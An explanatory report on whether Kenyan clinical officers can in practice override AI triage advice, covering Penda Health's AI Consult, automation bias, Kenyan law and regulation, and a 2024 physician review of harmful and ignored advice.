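# Clinical Officers and the Practical Ability to Override AI Triage Recommendations

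## Clinical officers, AI recommendations and what overriding requires

A clinical officer is a licensed mid-level clinician who diagnoses, treats and refers patients. Clinical officers provide much of the primary care in Kenya and several other African countries, often in clinics with no doctor to consult. Since 2024, some Kenyan officers have used artificial intelligence (AI) software that reads their typed notes and gives advice on the patient they are seeing. The main example is AI Consult, which uses a large language model and is built into the medical record system of Penda Health, a private clinic network in Nairobi.

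AI Consult, like nearly every tool of its kind, leaves the final decision to the clinician. This formal authority can come from law, an employer's policy or the software's design. The practical ability to override is having the time, knowledge, information and backing to use that authority when the advice is wrong. Overriding a recommendation means deciding against it after considering it. An officer who clicks past a message without reading it has ignored it, even if the software logs ignoring and overriding the same way.

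### Who clinical officers are

The clinical officer profession exists because doctors are scarce. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many governments have responded by giving part of the doctor's work to people with shorter training. In 2008, according to *Evaluating the role of clinical officers in providing reproductive health services*, 25 of the region's 47 countries used such clinicians, who cost less to train than physicians, start work sooner and are easier to keep in rural posts.

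Their weight in the health system differs a great deal from country to country. Ajayi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*, collected official figures for four countries:

| Country | Clinical officers or nearest equivalent | Per 10,000 people | Doctors per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 25,400 (2021) | 5.18 | 2.61 |
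| Uganda | 13,627 (2022) | 3.08 | 1.76 |
| South Africa | 1,089 clinical associates (2021) | 0.08 | 4.31 |
| Nigeria | none | none | 3.86 |

The South African densities count only people who rely on public healthcare. Clinical associates there work under supervision for five years before they may practise independently. In Nigeria, community health officers and extension workers do much of the work that clinical officers do elsewhere. *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* reports that they make up 42% of primary care staff, compared with 8% for nurses. Findings about Kenyan officers should therefore apply more readily to Uganda than to South Africa or Nigeria.

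Kenya has about two clinical officers for every doctor, and 62% of the officers work in the private sector. Among the interns the health ministry posted from July 2026, the ratio is more than three to one, with 2,096 diploma and 705 degree clinical officers but only 875 medical officers, according to Radio Generation's *Health Ministry posts 6,360 healthcare interns for 2026/2027 programme* (2026). A Senate committee heard that over 5,400 clinical officer graduates were still waiting for an internship, some since 2022, according to Radio Generation's *Senate report exposes delays shaking clinical officers' welfare and staffing system*. In *Why Kenya has jobless health workers as hospitals struggle with staff shortages*, Njaaga finds that unemployment and understaffing coexist across the health professions. Patients' queues to see a clinical officer are therefore partly a result of budgets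 and hiring.

Clinical officers usually take a three-year diploma, though some take a degree. The Clinical Officers Council, which regulates the profession, requires graduates to sit an examination and serve a one-year internship before they can register and obtain a licence (*Registration and Licensure*). Kenya's *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act* allows licensed officers to examine patients, diagnose, order laboratory tests and imaging, prescribe treatment and perform procedures within the scope of their training. That list does not include referral, although officers refer patients every day. Officers must work for three years under a senior clinical officer or senior medical officer before they can open their own practice. This requirement does not apply to officers employed by the government, so a newly licensed officer can be the only clinician in a rural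 dispensary.

Few clinical officers have specialist training in primary care. According to Linley's *Family Health Clinical Officers* (2024), Kenya has about 200 family physicians for more than 54 million people, and clinical officers do much of the same work. The government launched a higher diploma in family health for clinical officers in 2018, and the first class at Kijabe, a mission hospital that helped write the curriculum, graduated in 2023.

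Clinical officers' daily work is already close to triage. *The role of Clinical Officers in the Kenyan health system* (Mbindyo, Blaauw and English, 2013) draws on 68 interviews around six Kenyan hospitals, including 40 with clinical officers. Interviewees most often described the officers' role as a "filter". An officer saw every patient first and sent them home, to a special clinic, to a doctor or to a ward. Officers in outpatient departments described a heavy workload, night shifts, little or no autonomy and, at some sites, shortages of supplies. Faith-based hospitals generally placed a doctor in the department as backup, while officers in government hospitals mostly managed by themselves. The study is old and covered only hospitals. The paper acknowledges that officers who work as the only clinician in a health centre might have answered differently. A second opinion from software would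 matter most to those officers.

### What the software recommends

An AI triage recommendation is advice that software generates from information about a particular patient. It covers how urgent the case is and whether the patient should wait, have a test, be treated on site or go to another facility. Triage recommendations are one kind of clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians during care. Most of the evidence on clinical officers comes from broader systems that advise on referral, diagnosis and treatment together.

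A language model inside a medical record has the text the officer has entered so far, plus any guidelines its designers supplied. The officer can also see the patient's colour, hear the breathing, and ask the mother again. The software will often draw on broader medical knowledge than the officer has, so the officer's best grounds for an override are what they know about this patient but have not typed.

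An officer who sends a patient home in error may never hear what happened next, because the patient goes elsewhere or does not come back. Experience therefore teaches the officer little about when to distrust triage advice.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow it or reject it. The four combinations have very different consequences.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
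|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The patient gets suitable care | The patient loses the benefit of good advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | The error reaches the patient | The officer stops the error |

Two rates summarise the table: the share of right advice that officers follow (*F*) and the share of wrong advice that they reject (*R*). Officers who are able to override in practice have both a high *R* and a high *F*. Either alone is easy to achieve, since an officer who rejects all advice has an *R* of 100% and one who accepts all advice has an *F* of 100%.

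Hospitals and software companies more often count the raw override rate, the share of all recommendations that clinicians reject. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the raw rate is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*) + *p* × *R*.

The override rate alone cannot determine both *F* and *R*. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and each rejects ten. Officer A rejects exactly the ten wrong ones, so both *F* and *R* are 100%. Officer B follows all ten wrong ones and rejects ten right ones, so *F* is 89% and *R* is zero. Both have an override rate of 10%. A colleague who dismissed every tenth recommendation without reading it would have the same rate, with an *F* of about 90% and an *R* of about 10%. An officer who rejects wrong advice no more often than right advice is not exercising judgement, whatever their override rate.

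In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against interpreting the raw override rate on its own. A rate near zero may result from uncritical acceptance, but also from an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may result from clinicians no longer reading the recommendations.

To measure *F* and *R* properly, a reviewer must go back over the cases and judge which recommendations were right. Wrong ones may be rare. If 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 wrong ones, and a finding that officers rejected half of those would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in each direction. A recommendation can also have several parts. If an officer orders the test that the software proposed but refuses the drug, the reviewer must decide which column of the table the case belongs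 in.

### The steps of an override

In a hypothetical case, a mother brings in a two-year-old with a cough and fever. The officer enters the complaint, temperature and breathing rate, and the software recommends treatment at home. As the officer writes the prescription, the mother mentions that the child has been unable to drink since morning. A child who cannot drink needs urgent referral, so the recommendation is wrong even though it fits what the officer entered.

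A clinical officer can override an AI recommendation only after seeing it on the screen and reading it. An officer with thirty people waiting on the bench outside may not read it.

The officer then has to *doubt* it, by connecting the mother's remark with the words on the screen. This takes clinical knowledge, so training matters, but it also takes attention, and Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads. The software's past record is little help, so doubt usually has to start from the case at hand. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Clinicians saw its output one patient at a time, so they had no way to see the pattern.

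Next the officer has to *check* the recommendation by offering the child water and watching, examining again, opening the guideline or telephoning someone senior. Each of these takes minutes, and some require a person or equipment that the clinic lacks. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where checking is easy, as when a program marks a spot on an image and the doctor looks at it, and that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one unaided. He offers this as a hypothesis, which no trial has yet tested. If it holds, officers without a colleague or a laboratory will find it hardest to check the kind of advice that language models give.

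To override an AI recommendation, the officer must weigh their own observation against a confident recommendation, then act on their decision. Acting means writing a referral letter and arranging transport, when a mother may have no money for the journey or the hospital. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Penda Health tested AI Consult, clinicians found it uncomfortable to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient. An officer whose own doubts arose that late would feel the same discomfort.

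Last, the officer has to *answer* for the decision to a manager, the family or the regulator, and the law on this is complicated. If the officer refers the child but doesn't record the mother's remark, anyone who later reviews the file will see sound advice rejected without explanation. This is a good argument for a rule Sánchez takes from a medical ethicist, that clinicians should write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, though it gives them more to type.

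Workload mainly affects noticing and checking, but it also makes officers less likely to doubt. Training affects doubting, checking and deciding. Management has most influence over acting and answering, because managers control transport, senior cover and what happens to an officer who disagreed with the software. Managers also write the rosters, so they are partly responsible for the workload problem.

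The steps depend on one another, and small failures add up. If each of the first five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the officer would complete only 59% of the overrides that patients needed. If officers lack the time to complete the check in half of all cases, training them to be sceptical cannot raise *R* above 50%. The last step can also affect the earlier ones, because an officer who expects trouble for disagreeing may stop looking for reasons to disagree.

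### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead an officer to follow wrong advice (a commission error), for example by giving a drug that the software wrongly proposed, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an omission error).

The clearest measurement of commission errors that Sánchez found comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, its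 error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care was at stake, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but is a poor guide to its size in a clinic. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, which is not encouraging for clinical officers, who may work alone soon after their internship.

The effect of wrong advice may not depend on whether it comes from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Clinical officers spend their careers referring difficult cases to doctors. It is unclear whether that habit makes them more deferential to software, and a study of radiologists cannot settle the question.

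Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts because there are many of them or because many are unhelpful. About 88% of the sepsis model's alerts were false, and a busy nurse or doctor who learns to dismiss such alerts is responding sensibly to experience. The harm falls on patients whose alerts are among the 12% that are correct. At Penda Health, Korom and colleagues found that when the threshold for flagging a problem was too low, the excess alerts were obvious at once, and clinicians were at risk of starting to ignore them.

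Automation bias lowers *R* because officers accept wrong advice, while fatigue lowers *F* because they override correct advice. Fatigue also raises the raw override rate, so it can be mistaken for independent judgement. The same officer can show both in one shift, trusting the software on an unfamiliar case and dismissing its tenth message about a missing temperature.

### Why reassurance is harder to override than a warning

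Software can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real problem. Officers are much more likely to catch the false alarm, because a warning gives them something specific to check, such as a drug, a dose or a missing test. When the software wrongly indicates that nothing is amiss, the officer has to suspect a problem that nobody has mentioned and then search for it.

Screen design widens the difference. In AI Consult, a red alert, the most severe signal, is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, whereas "no concerns" is shown by a green tick that its designers meant to be unobtrusive. This is a reasonable way to limit alert fatigue, but an officer may hardly register a wrong green tick as advice, and so fail at the first step of overriding it.

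The effort involved also gives a tired officer at the end of a shift a reason to reject warnings and accept reassurance, whether or not either is correct. Dismissing a warning usually saves work, since the plan stands and the next patient can come in. Investigating further despite a reassuring recommendation adds work, such as another examination, a referral, or a test that the patient may have to pay for.

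Evidence on wrong reassurance is thin. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set was deliberately built to include an unusually large number of software errors. The researchers could detect the effect only because they knew beforehand which images contained cancer. A clinic's log shows when an officer dismissed a warning, but a visit in which the officer wrongly accepted a green tick looks like any other uneventful visit. To find these errors, someone would have to trace the patients whom the software and the officer had both judged fit to go home.

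## What law and employers say about overriding AI

A Kenyan clinical officer who rejects AI advice does so under a general licence to practise. Kenya has no law specifically on AI in force, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide. A bill introduced in 2026 would have required a way for people to override AI systems, but a Senate committee rejected it. That year, the medical device regulator produced a software guideline that mainly places duties on manufacturers.

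### What the Clinical Officers Act makes officers answer for

The Act lists what licensed officers may do, from examining patients to prescribing, which gives them formal authority over the triage decision. The text in the Laws of Kenya does not mention AI, require officers to follow a recommendation, or protect those who reject one.

Under the Act, a Disciplinary Committee investigates complaints from the public. If it finds negligence or malpractice after an inquiry, it can fine the officer, or suspend or revoke their registration and licence. The officer has a right to be heard, in person or through an advocate, and can appeal to the High Court within 60 days. The chair of the Kenya Clinical Officers Association leads the committee, and two of its other members must be clinical officers, one from public service and one from private practice. An officer defending an override would therefore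 face at least some people who know the work.

A 2019 amendment requires every officer to take out professional indemnity cover each year and every health institution to insure itself against its staff's professional liability. The Act does not specify what these policies must include, so officers would have to check whether theirs covers care given with AI software. The institution's insurance also gives managers a financial interest in how officers respond to alerts.

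### The regulator's decision on AI Consult

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, determined that AI Consult fell outside its scope, according to Agweyu and colleagues' account of the 2025 randomized trial. The researchers therefore did not apply for a local equivalent of an investigational device exemption, which is permission to test an unapproved device on patients. They give no reason for the board's finding. An ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission authorised the trial, and an independent board monitored patients' safety. None of these approvals was a device regulator's review of the product.

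The Pharmacy and Poisons Board has since written a guideline on medical device software, but published accounts differ on its status. An opinion article in The Standard, *What AI Bill and PPB Software Device Rules Mean for Healthcare businesses* (2026), describes it as in force since February 2026. The Star (2026) reported in late April that the board had published it the week before. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it a draft, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting it.

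The guideline seems meant to cover products like AI Consult. The Standard lists clinical decision support systems among the regulated software, and Ngugi includes AI that helps clinicians make medical decisions. None of the four accounts mentions a new decision on AI Consult. The Star reports that earlier Kenyan rules covered software only under general provisions for medical devices. That may help explain the board's original finding.

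The guideline sorts software into four risk classes based on its medical use, the significance of the information it gives and the seriousness of the condition. Advice on whether a sick child needs a hospital would presumably fall into a high-risk class. According to Ouma, manufacturers must supply clinical evidence, show the intended use and safety warnings within the interface, and report annually on the product's performance. The board is also asking developers to train their models on Kenyan data.

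These duties should make wrong recommendations rarer, but they would do less to help officers reject those that remain. Ouma names accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as the measures that developers must use to validate AI models, and developers can measure all three without an officer using the software. A product could score well on them and still present its advice in a way that makes errors hard to catch. An on-screen warning about the cases the product handles badly would help an officer doubt the advice, but the officer would still need time to check it. None of the duties in these accounts requires a clinic to provide that time.

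The Standard's article advises clinics to confirm that each AI tool is registered, appoint someone to oversee compliance, and keep a file on the tool's performance and limitations. Clinics would benefit from letting their clinical officers read that file.

### The override clause in the AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, came closer to a rule on overriding AI. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the Bill treated AI in healthcare as high-risk. It required designers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to provide for human oversight of critical decisions, including a mechanism for "a qualified person to intervene or override the system's outputs" where a decision might affect human rights, safety or societal well-being.

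The Bill left much of the detail to regulations a minister would write later, including which decisions were critical and what form the mechanism should take. The clause concerned decisions "made by the system", so a clinic could have argued that it did not apply to AI Consult, which advises an officer who then decides. The digest does not define "qualified person". A licensed clinical officer would seem to qualify, but the regulations might have required someone more senior for some decisions, and a rural dispensary could not have supplied such a person.

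If the clause applied, AI Consult would probably already meet its central requirement, because officers can disregard the advice. The clause would secure their formal authority to override, but the digest mentions no duty to train them, give them time or protect them from an employer who disagrees. The education it describes is AI literacy programmes for the public and reskilling for workers whose jobs AI affects.

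Enforcement of the clause would also have been indirect. The digest's list of offences does not include failing to provide a means of override. Prosecutors could have pursued a private clinic for breaching the new AI commissioner's ethical guidelines, which were to cover human oversight, but only if the breach resulted in bias, discrimination or harm. The maximum penalty was a fine of one million shillings, six months in prison, or both. A government dispensary could have faced a heavier penalty under a separate offence, which covered public-sector use of AI that breached the Act and prejudiced public benefit or rights. That offence carried a fine of up to five million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both.

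In October, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Senate's information and communication technology committee had rejected the Bill. The committee considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for young local companies. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed until the country had a national policy. Neither article reports an objection to human oversight, so a later bill could revive the clause.

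Ngugi cites the Data Protection Act of 2019 as partial cover because it recognises automated decisions. The Act fits clinical advice awkwardly, because an officer who accepts every recommendation unread still formally makes each decision. A rule about automated decisions might therefore never apply, however little judgement the officer used.

### What employers permit

Because there is so little law on overriding AI, the employer's policy matters more. During the trial, Penda's officers could accept, modify or disregard AI Consult's suggestions, and Agweyu and colleagues report that nobody introduced extra incentives or enforcement to promote its use. Officers also kept full responsibility for managing their patients, including decisions to escalate or refer. Earlier in 2025, outside the trial, Penda's managers had worked to get officers to follow the alerts. An employer can therefore have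 a written policy that allows overrides while making clear that it prefers officers to follow the AI.

The officers' authority also affected the trial's safeguards. The researchers set no formal stopping rules for efficacy in advance, reasoning that the software supported clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. The independent monitoring board could still recommend stopping the trial if safety concerns arose. But the researchers' reasoning relies on officers to catch the software's errors. If officers cannot do so in practice, the difference between advising a clinician and managing a patient is smaller than that reasoning assumes.

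### Liability for following advice and for rejecting it

An officer can be liable whichever way they decide. Suppose the officer treating the two-year-old who cannot drink follows the software's wrong advice and sends the child home, and the child dies. In common-law countries such as Kenya, negligence generally depends on whether care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner. A competent officer who heard the mother's remark would have referred the child. The officer could argue that the software was misleading, but the Clinical Officers Act provides no specific defence for relying on it. The officer's formal authority to override the software would count against them, because they could have rejected the advice.

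If the software correctly recommends urgent referral but the officer decides that the child is well enough to go home, the legal test is the same, but the evidence is worse for the officer. If the advice came as a red alert, the clinic's system may have a record that the officer acknowledged it, which makes it hard for the officer to claim not to have known of the danger. The officer's best protection would be a note of the examination and the reasons for disagreeing. The note would not excuse a careless decision, but it would show that the officer decided against referral rather than overlooking the advice.

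In either case the family might also seek compensation from the clinic, which must carry insurance for its staff. The Disciplinary Committee can remove a licence only from a clinical officer. It has no such power over a developer that supplied bad advice, or over a manager who rostered one officer for a crowded clinic, unless that manager is also a clinical officer.

Fear of liability probably discourages officers from dismissing a warning more than from referring a patient despite reassuring advice. An officer who dismisses a warning leaves evidence of that decision if the patient deteriorates. One who makes such a referral has less reason to fear a negligence complaint, although the family may resent the cost of the journey. Officers worried about discipline would therefore tend to follow warnings, including wrong ones, and to refer more often. Fatigue has the opposite effect, making them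 more likely to dismiss warnings and accept reassurance. The law alone does not show which effect is stronger in a Kenyan clinic.

Kenya could reduce the legal uncertainty without passing an AI statute. The Clinical Officers Council is already responsible for promoting codes of practice and accrediting continuing education, and the health minister can make rules on professional practice after consulting the council. A code could establish that rejecting AI advice for a recorded clinical reason is not in itself misconduct. Officers would still answer for negligent care, but they would know beforehand what the committee expected them to record.

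## Kenya, 2024: how clinical officers handled harmful advice

Penda's clinical officers had full formal authority to reject AI Consult's advice from the time the tool was introduced in February 2024. When physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from that year, they found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those visits, at least part of the harmful advice matched the officer's final notes. Officers made much less use of advice that could have prevented harm.

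### How version 1 worked

The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button in the medical record during a visit and chose one of four options. The "comprehensive consult" gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the history or examination. The "summarised consult" gave one paragraph of practical steps. Penda added it after officers complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic. The third option gave a management plan for the diagnosis already entered. The fourth, which Penda introduced in September 2024, rated the officer's notes.

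The system then sent everything entered for that visit, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the answer appeared in a text box. An officer could ask before ordering tests, after getting the results or after writing the prescription, so the model sometimes received a full record and sometimes only a complaint and a temperature. Penda had not trained the model on Kenyan patients or connected it to Kenyan guidelines. Officers attended an orientation, which included a warning that the tool could make mistakes.

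The officers received advice only when they asked for it, so they should have noticed it more easily than an alert they hadn't requested. Noticing the advice is the first step in overriding it.

### What reviewers found in the advice

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases early in the rollout, scoring each AI response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not analyse one visit because the notes were too thin. It judged none of the responses unsafe, but found many cases in which officers had not acted on correct, practical advice.

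*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was a larger review, and its results were less reassuring. It covered visits to 16 Penda clinics between July and September 2024. Penda recruited 30 licensed Kenyan physicians through a public advertisement and trained them in a half-day workshop. The physicians compared the officer's notes at the time of the request with the AI's advice and the officer's final notes. At least one physician reviewed each visit, and a second rated a random tenth of the visits without seeing the first physician's scores.

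The physicians rated 99% of responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines. Hallucinations, meaning invented or clinically inaccurate statements, appeared in 50 visits (3.4%). In one, the model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

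Harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The physicians found it in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most frequent problems were an unsuitable drug (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37). Only 14 of the 1,469 responses departed from local guidelines, so the physicians considered at least 101 of the harmful responses broadly consistent with them. A long response can include one bad suggestion among several good ones, and an officer who checked only whether the response sounded like the guidelines could easily have missed it.

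Penda's own audit probably found no harmful advice because it used a different standard from the physicians. The physicians counted leaving out a critical diagnosis as harmful, whereas Penda's examples of harm were unnecessary tests, wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment. Chance is a less likely explanation. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none about one time in 3,000. If only the major concerns counted, it would contain none about one time in 12.

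The officers' own notes posed more risk than AI Consult's advice did. The physicians had safety concerns about the first version of the notes in 547 visits (37%), and in 137 of these they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. An officer who rejected all of its advice would have avoided AI Consult's errors but left all of their own uncorrected.

### Helpful advice ignored, harmful advice kept

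In 917 visits (62%), the officer made no change that the physicians could trace to the advice. Officers made minor changes in 358 visits and major changes in 194. One of the major changes involved a child who came in with a cough and abdominal pain. After the model flagged chronic soiling and possible constipation, the officer examined the child again, added a diagnosis and prescribed laxatives.

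The paper's figures on risk divide the 1,469 visits as follows:

| What happened | Visits |
|---|---|
| The first notes contained no risk, and nobody added one | 803 |
| The first notes contained a risk, and the officer kept to the same course | 420 |
| The first notes contained a risk, and the advice reduced it | 118 |
| The advice was harmful | 115 |
| The officer added a new risk that did not come from the advice | 13 |

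The advice removed the risk completely in 67 of the 118 visits and partly in 51, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. In 362 of the 420 visits where the officer kept to a risky course, the model had given explicit, helpful advice against it.

Among the 115 visits with harmful advice, the physicians judged that the officer had adopted it fully in 25 and partly in 42. In the other 48, the officer did not act on it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers followed 58% of harmful advice and 22% of beneficial advice. The 22% matches 118 of the 538 visits in which the first notes contained a risk and the advice was not harmful. It rises to about 25% without the 58 visits where the model gave no helpful guidance.

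In the terms used earlier, *R* (the share of wrong advice that officers reject) was 42%, with a confidence interval of 33% to 51%. *F* (the share of right advice that they follow) was about 22% in the visits where it mattered most. Officers therefore rejected about 78% of the advice that could have reduced a risk, compared with 42% of the advice that could have created one. Accepting or rejecting each response by coin toss would have produced higher values of both *R* and *F*, at about 50% each.

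### What the final notes can prove

The reviewers measured these two percentages differently, which explains some of why officers appear both too ready to accept advice and too reluctant to. For ordinary changes, they attributed a change to AI Consult only if it matched something specific in the advice and differed from the officer's first notes. For harmful advice, they judged whether the final record reflected it, which could happen because the officer had written the same thing before asking.

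This seems to have happened often. After the study, the researchers audited the 37 cases with major concerns and concluded that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. One reviewer had contributed ten of the 37. Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic that the child does not need, presses the button, and the model approves the prescription. If the officer changes nothing, harmful advice appears in the final notes, but the child would have received the same drug without the software. Failing to catch the error is a serious fault in a safety tool, but the model did not cause it.

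Missed diagnoses raise the same difficulty. For example, if the model does not mention meningitis and the officer has not thought of it either, the officer "follows" the advice by doing nothing.

By contrast, officers are counted as following helpful advice only if they change the notes. An officer who pressed the button but never read the answer would therefore appear to ignore helpful advice and, wherever the model had endorsed a mistake, to follow harmful advice. Officers left the notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so this inertia could produce much of the gap between 22% and 58%.

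The paper's main text does not report how many of the 67 cases involved errors the officer had already made. Assuming officers kept every error that the model's advice supported, they took up new harmful advice in 37 of 85 cases (44%) if that number was 30, but in 17 of 65 (26%) if it was 50. The lower rate is close to the rate for helpful advice. The finding that officers were more receptive to harmful advice than to good advice is therefore much less secure than the finding that they left good advice unused.

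Some officers clearly followed the model's harmful advice. The paper describes one who prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic after a harmful recommendation. Another showed the practical ability to override the model by rejecting an unsafe recommendation, reaching the correct diagnosis and referring the patient. For most of the 48 officers who did not act on harmful advice, we cannot tell from the notes whether they considered and rejected it or did not read it. The 42% is therefore an upper limit on how often officers considered harmful advice and rejected it, at least by the physicians' count of what was harmful.

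Even when an officer's change matches the advice, the match is weak evidence that the advice caused it. The researchers acknowledge that officers may have already thought of the change but not yet typed it when they pressed the button. The study also had no comparison group of visits without the tool, unlike the 2025 randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no resulting harm to patients. But a patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in either source, and 67 cases are too few to rule out an uncommon serious injury.

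### When officers asked for advice

The safety review covered only comprehensive consults, which were a minority of requests. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the system logs for all 258,106 patient episodes at Penda between 1 February and 1 October 2024. Staff used AI Consult in 56,050 of them (21.7%), and the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. Of their requests, 61% were for the summarised consult and 15% for the comprehensive one. One clinician described using the summary to save time and the comprehensive consult for learning and complex cases. The physicians may therefore have reviewed harder cases and longer answers than usual, and officers may handle a one-paragraph summary differently.

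Korom and colleagues put adoption of version 1 at about 60% of visits, without giving a date or a method. This can be reconciled with the 47%, which seems to be a share of all episodes, including dental, pharmacy and ultrasound visits, where staff hardly used the tool. The safety review counted clinical consultations, and found that officers used AI Consult in 36,670 of 78,366 (46.8%) from July to September. Use was rising, so September's rate must have been above that average. September accounted for about 39% of the quarter's requests. If it also accounted for 39% of the visits with AI Consult and a third of all consultations, officers used the tool in roughly 54% of consultations that month. Seven of the 16 clinics had already passed 60%, and Penda did not introduce version 2 until January 2025, so adoption of version 1 could plausibly have reached about 60% by the end of 2024.

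All these figures count visits in which someone pressed the button, and the safety review shows how often officers then changed nothing. They also don't show how widely use varied between clinics. In September, officers used the tool in 81% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 41% at Umoja 2, although officers at both had the same software and formal authority.

To find out why use varied, the researchers spoke to 42 staff from eight clinics, including 26 clinical officers, ten facility managers and four nurses. Seven of them took part in sessions that traced their decisions through a consultation. If a case looked familiar after the first questions, the officer might never ask AI Consult for advice. An officer who did ask would compare the answer with their own knowledge and experience, then follow or bypass it, and could ask again when test results arrived. Eighteen interviewees relied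 on AI Consult for many tasks, ten used it occasionally (often to confirm a decision), and six kept it for complex or unclear cases.

If an officer asks the model to confirm a wrong plan and the model's output confirms it, the officer has less reason to recheck the plan than before asking. The audit of major concerns suggests that confirming a wrong plan is a common way for the tool to fail.

### Trust, time and disagreement

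Seven interviewees recalled being sceptical or afraid when AI Consult arrived, partly because they thought it might replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. One clinician had attended more than three training sessions, run first by physicians and then by the IT team. The published account does not separate the effects of training and months of ordinary use.

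Staff could also rate each response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The physicians found harmful advice in 7.8% of the responses they reviewed. These figures are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and a busy officer may give a thumbs up to an answer that is useful overall. Still, the ratings show little sign that officers spotted harmful advice as it appeared.

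The disagreements with AI Consult that interviewees described were mostly about advice that did not fit local practice. It recommended drugs that were not sold in Kenya and tests that the clinic did not do. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs sometimes differed from the national protocol. Four people said it misidentified medicines, including one who said it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Officers can catch these errors from memory, but it is harder for them to notice a missing diagnosis, which was the second most common type of harmful advice in the safety review.

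Agweyu and colleagues argue that suggestions poorly fitted to local conditions made officers lose confidence in the tool and ignore good advice as well. If so, these errors did harm even when officers caught them, because each successful override made officers less likely to consider helpful advice later.

Interviewees disagreed about whether AI Consult saved time. Nine thought it could lengthen a consultation, because they had to enter more detail and wait for a response, and poor internet connections made the wait longer. Thirteen said it saved them time they used to spend seeking second opinions. One said they no longer had to go from room to room to find a colleague. This helps a crowded clinic, but an officer who asks AI Consult instead of a colleague loses someone who could examine the patient and question the software's advice.

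The managers' role is less clear. The ten facility managers joined a group discussion to test the findings from the interviews. The paper's conclusion recommends "structured change management with clinical champions", but it does not describe what any champion did in 2024. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes peer champions and one-to-one coaching, but these date from the following year. The published interview themes do not include pressure from managers to accept advice or fear of the consequences of rejecting it, so they give no evidence that officers accepted harmful advice because they felt unable to refuse it.

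### Was overconfidence to blame?

Obong'o and colleagues attribute low use partly to overconfidence. Version 1 helped only officers who suspected they needed help. An officer who mistakes a dangerous illness for a familiar one doesn't suspect this, so the tool would go unused in some of the visits where it could help most.

The interviews support the first part of this argument, since officers did skip the tool when a case seemed routine. But the researchers did not measure whether the officers' confidence was justified. To do that, they would have had to review the visits in which officers skipped the tool and count how many contained errors that AI Consult could have caught. Skipping the tool for a plain cold may be sensible when the waiting room is full, because it saves a few minutes.

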